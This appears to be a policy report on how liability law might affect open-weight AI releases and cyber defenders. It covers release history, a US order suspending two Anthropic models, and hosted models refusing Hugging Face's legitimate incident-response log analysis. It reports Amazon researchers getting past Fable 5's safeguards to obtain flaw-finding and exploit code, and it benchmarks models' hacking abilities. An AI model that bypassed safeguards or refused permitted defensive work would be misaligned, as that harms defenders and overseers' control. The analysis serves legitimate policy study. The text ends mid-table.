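In the summer of 2024, opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would reduce open releases. Meta complained that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. The company expected developers to publish less for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with their models. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source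 models". The coalition letter that R Street published warned of a "gradual legislated phasing out". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's aims but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, worried that companies building on open models would avoid any model its developer might have to shut down. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The newsletter post Accountable AI's *SB 1047* considered predictions that the bill would damage large developers and have side effects on open-weight models, and found neither convincing.

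Few of these predictions included a date or a number. The Markup reported an exception from Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, who predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

Newsom's veto means that nobody can test this prediction directly, but Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones even without the law. In the benchmark scores that Qiu and colleagues collected, DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, got 87.2% on a test of general knowledge, while Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, got 84.5%. If Newsom had signed the bill, its opponents could have cited this as proof of a chilling effect. A fall in American open releases after a law passes is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it.

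### What Western developers published from 2024 to 2026

Western developers fell far behind in releasing key open-weight models, judging by a list in the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026). Western companies made six of the eight models on the list from 2023 and 2024, but only one of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The list is one expert's selection, and it leaves out Meta's Llama 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron models, although Lambert singles out Nvidia for releasing a good part of its training data as well as weights.

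They began to recover in the autumn of 2026. Capelouto (2026), in *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, reported in early October that several Western companies had released open-source models within a week. The main decisions by Meta, OpenAI and Mistral were:

| Date | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta | Published Llama 3.1 |
| July 2024 | Mistral | Published Mistral Large 2 |
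| August 2025 | OpenAI | Published gpt-oss |
| April 2026 | Meta | Released Muse Spark as a closed model |
| August 2026 | Meta | Published Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer |
| October 2026 | Meta | Published Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed |
| October 2026 | Mistral | Announced Mistral Large 4, with weights to follow |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that can run on two high-end desktop computers. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) estimates that this model and Beam, from the American start-up Reflection, roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. Without them, he writes, more than twenty Chinese models would have been ahead of the best Western one. As of 17 October, Mistral had still not released the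 weights of Large 4.

The timing doesn't suggest that safety duties stopped these companies from publishing weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss in the same month that the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Meta published Muse Spark Open after California's SB 53 took effect and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines. SB 53 also requires much the same paperwork for open and closed models, so it gave Meta little reason to keep Muse Spark's weights closed in April. None of this shows how developers would respond to strict liability, which would cost them far more than publishing a report.

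### Law, money or safety?

In July 2024 Meta decided not to offer its advanced multimodal models (which handle pictures as well as text) in Europe, a decision Lofgren blamed on Europe's "precautionary rules". This suggests that regulation can limit where a company releases a model. But Meta withheld the models only from Europe, and Lofgren didn't attribute the decision to liability.

Meta's later decisions fit a safety explanation fairly well. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. In spring 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and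 biological abilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* attributes the closed version's acceptable level of risk partly to "deployment safeguards". Published weights would lack that protection. Before publishing Muse Spark Open in October, Meta gave it additional safety training and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. Zuckerberg had also promised in August that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

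The same decisions also made commercial sense. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Llama 4 had been poorly received, and Muse Spark was the first product of a complete overhaul of Meta's AI work. Meta had an obvious reason to sell access to it. By October Meta had the stronger Muse Wonder to sell, so giving away an older model cost it less. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with version 1.3.

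The licence also protects some of Meta's revenue, because companies that use the model in their products and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement. Meta closed its best model and partly opened a weaker one, which is close to what Qiu and colleagues' game predicts. Wang cited both security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

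Zuckerberg gave a political reason for Meta's return to open weights. In an essay covered by ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. That argument also suits Meta because it is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's safety research supported releasing gpt-oss's weights. Before the release, the company's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* found that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" level for biological risk. A developer worried about lawsuits would have good reason to run the same test, because the result would help it show that it took reasonable care.

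Nvidia and Mistral have commercial reasons to publish weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it can profit when more companies run their own models. Open-weight companies such as Mistral earn money by adapting models for customers and hosting them, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). These companies have attracted much less investment than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could be less able to absorb new legal costs.

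Outsiders cannot easily tell whether fear of liability affects a company's decisions. A company that keeps a model closed to avoid lawsuits can say it did so for safety, and a company lobbying against a bill has reason to exaggerate its fears, so their actions are better evidence. Meta warned in 2024 that liability would discourage open releases, yet it published Muse Spark Open while the AI LEAD Act, which would cover models already released, was before the Senate. Perhaps Meta's lawyers thought the bill was unlikely to pass, in which case the release shows only that a remote threat of liability did not deter a very rich company. A small developer that withheld a model because of the same threat might never have said so.

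### The July 2026 industry letter

On 24 July 2026, while some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, a group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to fund shared computing and training resources and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

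The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. PPC Land later counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. The list has since grown to more than 200, but Anthropic has still not signed.

Many signatories would profit from more open releases. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers that customers use to run open-weight models. Meta and Mistral publish such models. DoorDash, Uber and Spotify can save money by using them. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed. Their support is more relevant to the claim about defence, though they too may want cheaper models for their products. Other signatories include Mozilla and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects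 AI.

The leading closed labs also have interests at stake. PPC Land reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, complained about this. Commercial motives don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they make the number of signatures weak evidence of whether open weights improve security.

The letter never mentions liability, which was central to the campaign against SB 1047 two years earlier. The signatories may have been responding to the more immediate threat of a ban. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The letter is evidence that these companies oppose restrictions on publishing, but it doesn't show how they would respond if they had to pay for harm.

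### Do legal costs raise the price of closed models?

Liability and compliance costs affect prices differently. If each extra customer adds some risk of a lawsuit, a developer has reason to add the expected cost to its price. An annual audit costs about the same however many customers the developer has, so raising the price may not be the most profitable response. But if audits drive smaller competitors out of the market, the remaining companies can charge more.

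The direct effect on prices could be too small to notice. An expected liability of $50 million over five years is $10 million a year, or 0.2% of sales for a company that sells $5 billion of AI services annually. Competition moves prices by much more than that. In July 2026 Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below similar models, and Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing had "very high margins". According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on selling AI can't do.

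Mozilla calculated in September that the best open-weight model scored three points lower than the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Neither this price difference nor Meta's low price is evidence that legal costs have made closed models more expensive. Showing that would require comparing prices for similar models before and after a rule took effect, which is difficult because developers replace their models every few months.

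Liability could raise prices more by reducing competition than by adding legal costs. Brookings argues that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones. In a hypothetical case, a security team could do the same work with a closed model for $100,000 a year or an open-weight model for $60,000. If the closed developer passed on its legal costs in full, its model would cost the team about $200 more. If the open-weight model was never published, the team would pay $40,000 more, and the closed developer would have less reason to keep its price down. The loss would be smaller if the team could use another open-weight model, such as one from a developer outside the rule's reach.

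## What happens to defenders when a closed model is withdrawn or refuses?

A security team that relies on a closed model can suddenly lose access to it or find that it refuses a task. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone. In July, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, so its team used an open-weight model instead. Liability law caused neither event, but they show how defenders cope without a closed model, which they might have to do if liability made developers more cautious.

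### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations look for flaws in their own software. SC Media puts the membership at about 200.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

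The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main law on exports with both civilian and military uses. The Act lets the department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

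The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

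Anthropic replied that the bypass was much narrower than that. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined Fable's safeguards before and after its June changes and agreed that they were extremely strong.

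On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 at the same time, but was still working with the government to restore access for foreign Glasswing partners. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

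### How much did defenders lose in June?

Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and more than a hundred other security specialists published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. It asked the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they were "not uniquely good" and that many of them used other models for the same work every day. They also argued that writing secure code requires checking whether it is secure, so a model's ability to do that doesn't make it an offensive tool. If the government regulated models, they wanted it to rely on scientific evaluations, make the rules democratically and give developers time to fix problems.

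The letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". A developer who believed this would have good reason to block more security requests.

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other", SC Media reports. If other models can do the same work as Fable and Mythos, defenders lose little when those two disappear. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos.

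The objection is fair, though defenders lost more with Mythos than with Fable. Fable's safeguards already blocked penetration testing and much of the work of finding flaws, so a security team could replace most of what Fable did for it with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn demonstrations of individual flaws into fully autonomous attacks. Glasswing partners who wanted to test their systems against such attacks therefore went without a capability that no public model offered, in most cases for at least two weeks.

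There is little evidence of actual damage. The letter doesn't name a patch that a team had to delay or an attack that succeeded because of the suspension. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* says that many users had begun using Fable for real work in its three days online, but this is one newsletter's impression and concerns work in general. A team would also find it easier to return to its old tools after three days with a model than after relying on it for a year.

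Alternative closed models might also be unavailable. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request. Security teams could still use GPT-5.5, but the episode suggests that a second American supplier is an imperfect backup, since the same government can restrict both. The government could not have recalled an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 from anyone who had already downloaded it.

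### The refusals at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face's AI tools detected the intrusion, but its staff did not yet know who was behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they had to work out what the intruder had done from a record of more than 17,000 events.

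The team first sent the records to frontier models through their developers' hosted services. The records were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work".

These refusals were probably mistakes, since Anthropic classifies log analysis and incident response as benign. Models refused no requests for log analysis in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, but those models were older, and ordinary logs may contain little that looks dangerous. To analyse a serious attack, a model has to read the attacker's tools, which its filters are designed to detect. A model may therefore handle a team's logs without trouble for months and then refuse them during an emergency.

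Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own hardware. The team used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. No attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company's systems.

Hugging Face says its analysis with AI took hours instead of the usual days. This compares analysis with and without AI, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was faster than Opus or Fable would have been without the refusals, or how long the refusals delayed the work. The team found a substitute during the incident, which suggests that the delay was manageable, but many organisations would have found the switch harder. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the hardware and knew which model to try. A hospital with two security staff might have spent the first day looking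 for hardware that could run the model.

People drew different lessons from the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission", and warned that a hosted service might flag a defender's account in the middle of an attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an attack.

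Delangue's company benefits when people use open-weight models, but others also support the advice. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." By "exception process" he meant asking a developer to relax its safeguards, which is the purpose of verified access.

### Who can get verified access?

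Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing itself. Anthropic planned to expand the project in the US and overseas, giving priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Everyone else has to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or to OpenAI's Daybreak programme:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it is for | Time to a decision |
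|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Target of two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | No target |
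| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | No published target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | No published target |

The checks cover both identity and security, since anyone who stole a vetted user's account would also get the relaxed safeguards. For Defense Access, organisations must confirm that their staff log in with more than a password and that they replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices, according to Anthropic. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait.

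OpenAI asks organisations to verify their business and then carries out its own checks of eligibility and suitability, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular staff or projects, and changes can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Enabling access is trivial on an ordinary day, but a team that had never done it could easily get it wrong during an attack.

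Approval can be quick. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) one morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher's application to its programme the same afternoon. That was in the programme's first months, before Anthropic divided it into tiers.

The programmes leave out several kinds of defender:

- **Freelance penetration testers.** Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. A small testing firm can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access, but if it lacks an accreditation or similar proof, it must be at least a year old and have two certified testers.
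- **Firms that protect other people's networks.** Anthropic requires a separate approval for client work, which takes about a week, and doesn't yet approve products that let customers put questions to the model. OpenAI bars customer-facing use of Daybreak, though it has a separate partner programme for vetted security companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).
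- **People in some countries.** Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says it can't approve accounts where it is unavailable.
- **Organisations with strict data rules.** Anthropic waives its requirement to retain members' data only for internal work by organisations that already have such an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

Small hospitals and town councils are eligible in principle, but someone there has to know the programmes exist, apply before an attack and keep up with the security requirements.

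### Changes since July

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified-access programme after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). In August it introduced the Blue and Red tiers along with GPT-5.6-Cyber. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its own programme with three tiers and added Mythos models, which had been available mainly through Glasswing. A hospital's security team can now apply for a version of Mythos and expect an answer in about two days, whereas in June it would have needed a place among some 200 partners.

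Ordinary users may also meet fewer refusals since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

Other changes make access harder. Since 1 October, individuals have needed a physical security key to use Daybreak Blue. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods, even in its lowest tier, and will no longer accept long-lived access keys. These rules protect the programmes against stolen accounts, but they give small organisations more to set up.

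OpenAI has become more cautious with its newest models. Astra was the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability, and it planned to limit the most advanced security features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In June, OpenAI said that vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5, then its recommended model for most defensive work, with relaxed safeguards. By late November, organisations with Blue access could use GPT-6 Sol with relaxed safeguards, but only those with Red access could do so with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A hospital with Blue access can therefore use the newest models only with the same safeguards as the public.

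Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed an unspecified number of individual Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told those users to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval. In August its help page said that people who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal. Some applicants can now try again, but support staff still can't overturn a decision.

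### Would liability make developers refuse more?

Developers bear little of the harm when they refuse an honest request. The customer may be annoyed or leave, but American tort law rarely makes anyone pay for declining to help a stranger. If the developer answers a dishonest request, a liability law might make it pay for damage from a resulting cyberattack. This gives developers a reason to refuse when they are unsure whether a request is honest.

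An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. A developer earns $1 from each request to analyse a piece of malicious code, and the answer saves an honest defender $50 of work. One request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who uses the answer to do $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 per request, so answering does about $40 more good than harm on average. But a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose an average of $9 per request and would prefer to refuse.

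The developer could also raise its price to $12, which defenders would pay to save $50 of work. Charging more is difficult if customers pay a flat subscription or the developer can't tell security requests from ordinary programming. If one request in 1,000 came from an attacker, the expected damage per request would be $100, and refusing would be better for everyone except the developer's customers. Without liability, the developer would keep answering, so more refusals are not always a bad result.

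Good filters would protect a developer under a negligence standard, but not under strict liability of the kind in the ARCH Act. But that Act applies only to catastrophes, so it would give developers less reason to refuse help with a minor website flaw than with an attack on a power grid.

The June suspension is the closest thing to direct evidence that legal pressure can increase refusals. Anthropic responded to government pressure that month by adding a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless requests, but softened the effect by passing blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. However, a government order that has already taken a company's best product off the market is much stronger pressure than a possible lawsuit years later. Fable 5.2's lower refusal rate five months later suggests that better filters can reverse some of the increase in refusals, apparently without allowing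 more misuse.

Liability would also give developers a reason to find out who their users are. If vetting reduced the share of attackers in the example to one in a million, the expected damage would fall to ten cents a request, and the developer would make 90 cents by answering. If vetting an organisation cost $500, it would pay for itself after about 560 requests. A bank's security team might send that many in a day, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software might never reach that number, and the developer would then have no commercial reason to vet them. Liability could therefore lead to good access for large customers and more refusals for everyone else.

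### Could better vetting replace open weights?

Supporters of closed models can argue that Hugging Face could have avoided the refusals by arranging verified access beforehand. Anthropic's lowest tier of access is meant for the work that its models refused, and Hugging Face would probably qualify. If every serious security team got verified access in advance, refusals would seldom lead them to use an open-weight model. The developer could still monitor vetted users and cut off those who abused their access, which nobody can do with published weights.

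Approval programmes are a good answer to most refusals, provided that teams apply in advance. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, so even a two-day wait for approval would have used up half of that time. Developers could shorten the wait by offering emergency approval to organisations under attack, although criminals would then pretend to be victims. Both companies warn that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked.

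Vetting does not protect defenders from losing access when a model is withdrawn. The Glasswing partners were among the most carefully selected users of any AI model, and they lost Mythos 5 the same evening everyone else lost Fable. A better legal process could help, such as one that required the government to give notice and exempt vetted defenders from withdrawal orders. The FRONTIER Act would allow such exemptions but not require them. Foreign defenders would still depend on another country's government, even if Anthropic had vetted them thoroughly.

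A team using a hosted model also has to send its data to an outside company. Hugging Face's records contained live credentials, which many investigators would hesitate to share during an attack, even if the model did not refuse to read them. Anthropic is developing a way for eligible organisations to keep the stored data in cloud systems they control. That would address part of this concern, but the model would still process the data on hardware outside the organisation.

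A security team has reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup in case the closed model it prefers for daily work is withdrawn or refuses. The backup doesn't have to match the best closed model, and the team would still have its copy if a law banned new open releases. Hugging Face could have used GLM-5.2 in July even if such a law had taken effect on July 1. The law would hurt defenders later, as attackers got better tools and the team's backup stayed the same.

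## How well do open-weight models do security work, and what do they cost?

The best open-weight models do security work about as well as the best closed models did roughly six months earlier. They usually cost less per task, but running one privately takes hardware, staff and checking, and a small team can easily spend more on these than it saves. A hospital that chooses an open-weight model gives up some ability in return for control.

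### AISI's comparison of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It used 70 short tasks, which included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorted the tasks by who could typically solve them:

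| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both comparisons came out the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit to 50 million tokens.

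AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Each model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best even when it was new.

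AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The estimate is for the best open-weight model on each test, and V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer test networks than short tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. But AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and may have slightly underestimated them.

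Using different tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's security abilities level with those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). But Opus 4.6 was no longer the best closed model by then. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

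### Has the gap changed since July?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in the same month, and AISI and CAISI tested it together. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, on any of them. The best closed models achieved it on about 20.

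Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI combined several security benchmarks into one index. He found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic described a shorter delay in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done in April. But the two models may not be equally good at this, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

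The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is from December and covers three new simulated networks with better defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well on them as Mythos 5, which dates from June. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few runs, that difference doesn't show that either model is better.

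| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Best of the time | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Best of the time | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
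| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | Three new networks | About 5 months |

The gap between open-weight and closed models therefore narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has stayed about the same since. AISI reached the same conclusion. The gap may be slightly wider for security than for other work. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January.

A five-month gap can mean a small or very large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models are improving. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed models solved it in every completed run, although a setup error gave them extra access at the start. General ability scores would not have predicted this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index,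 ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

Kimi K3.1 Pro's result also bears on whether developers can make open-weight models safer by leaving out dangerous training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the training data before it published the weights. If AISI tested the published version, the cut did not stop the model from matching Mythos 5. But *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI used a hosted version, so the published weights could be weaker.

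### What the gap means for a defender

CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, and AISI did the same in its tests of Mythos 5 and the two Astra models. Ordinary customers can't, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's safeguard test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. A penetration tester without verified access may therefore get more help from an open-weight model, even if a closed model is much better at the work.

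These tests also measure how well models attack systems, but most security teams spend more time finding flaws in their own code and investigating alerts. Two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, tested GLM-5.2 on this defensive work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model performed on par with leading US models in both tests.

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports results from two tests. Semgrep tested how well AI tools find a common website flaw, in which changing a number in a web address shows a user someone else's record. It scored them on F1, where 100% means finding every flaw with no false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% in one configuration and 28% in another. Semgrep's own product, which gives a model tools made for the task, scored 53%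 to 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's software.

Both companies sell the software that performed best, so they had a reason to emphasise it. Still, Semgrep's results suggest that a team can gain more from good tools than from switching models. The two Claude Code configurations were nine points apart, but the better one was only two points from GLM-5.2.

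Open-weight models have done worst on long jobs. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 had similar technical depth to Opus 4.6 on short tasks but was less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the long scenarios in one of Irregular's test suites. Kimi K3 solved some of them, a few months after closed models first did, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. An open-weight model may be good enough to explain a suspicious script but still be a poor choice for a penetration test that takes several days.

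### What a task costs

AISI compared costs using the prices that each developer advertises for its own hosted service:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-weight cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 40% |
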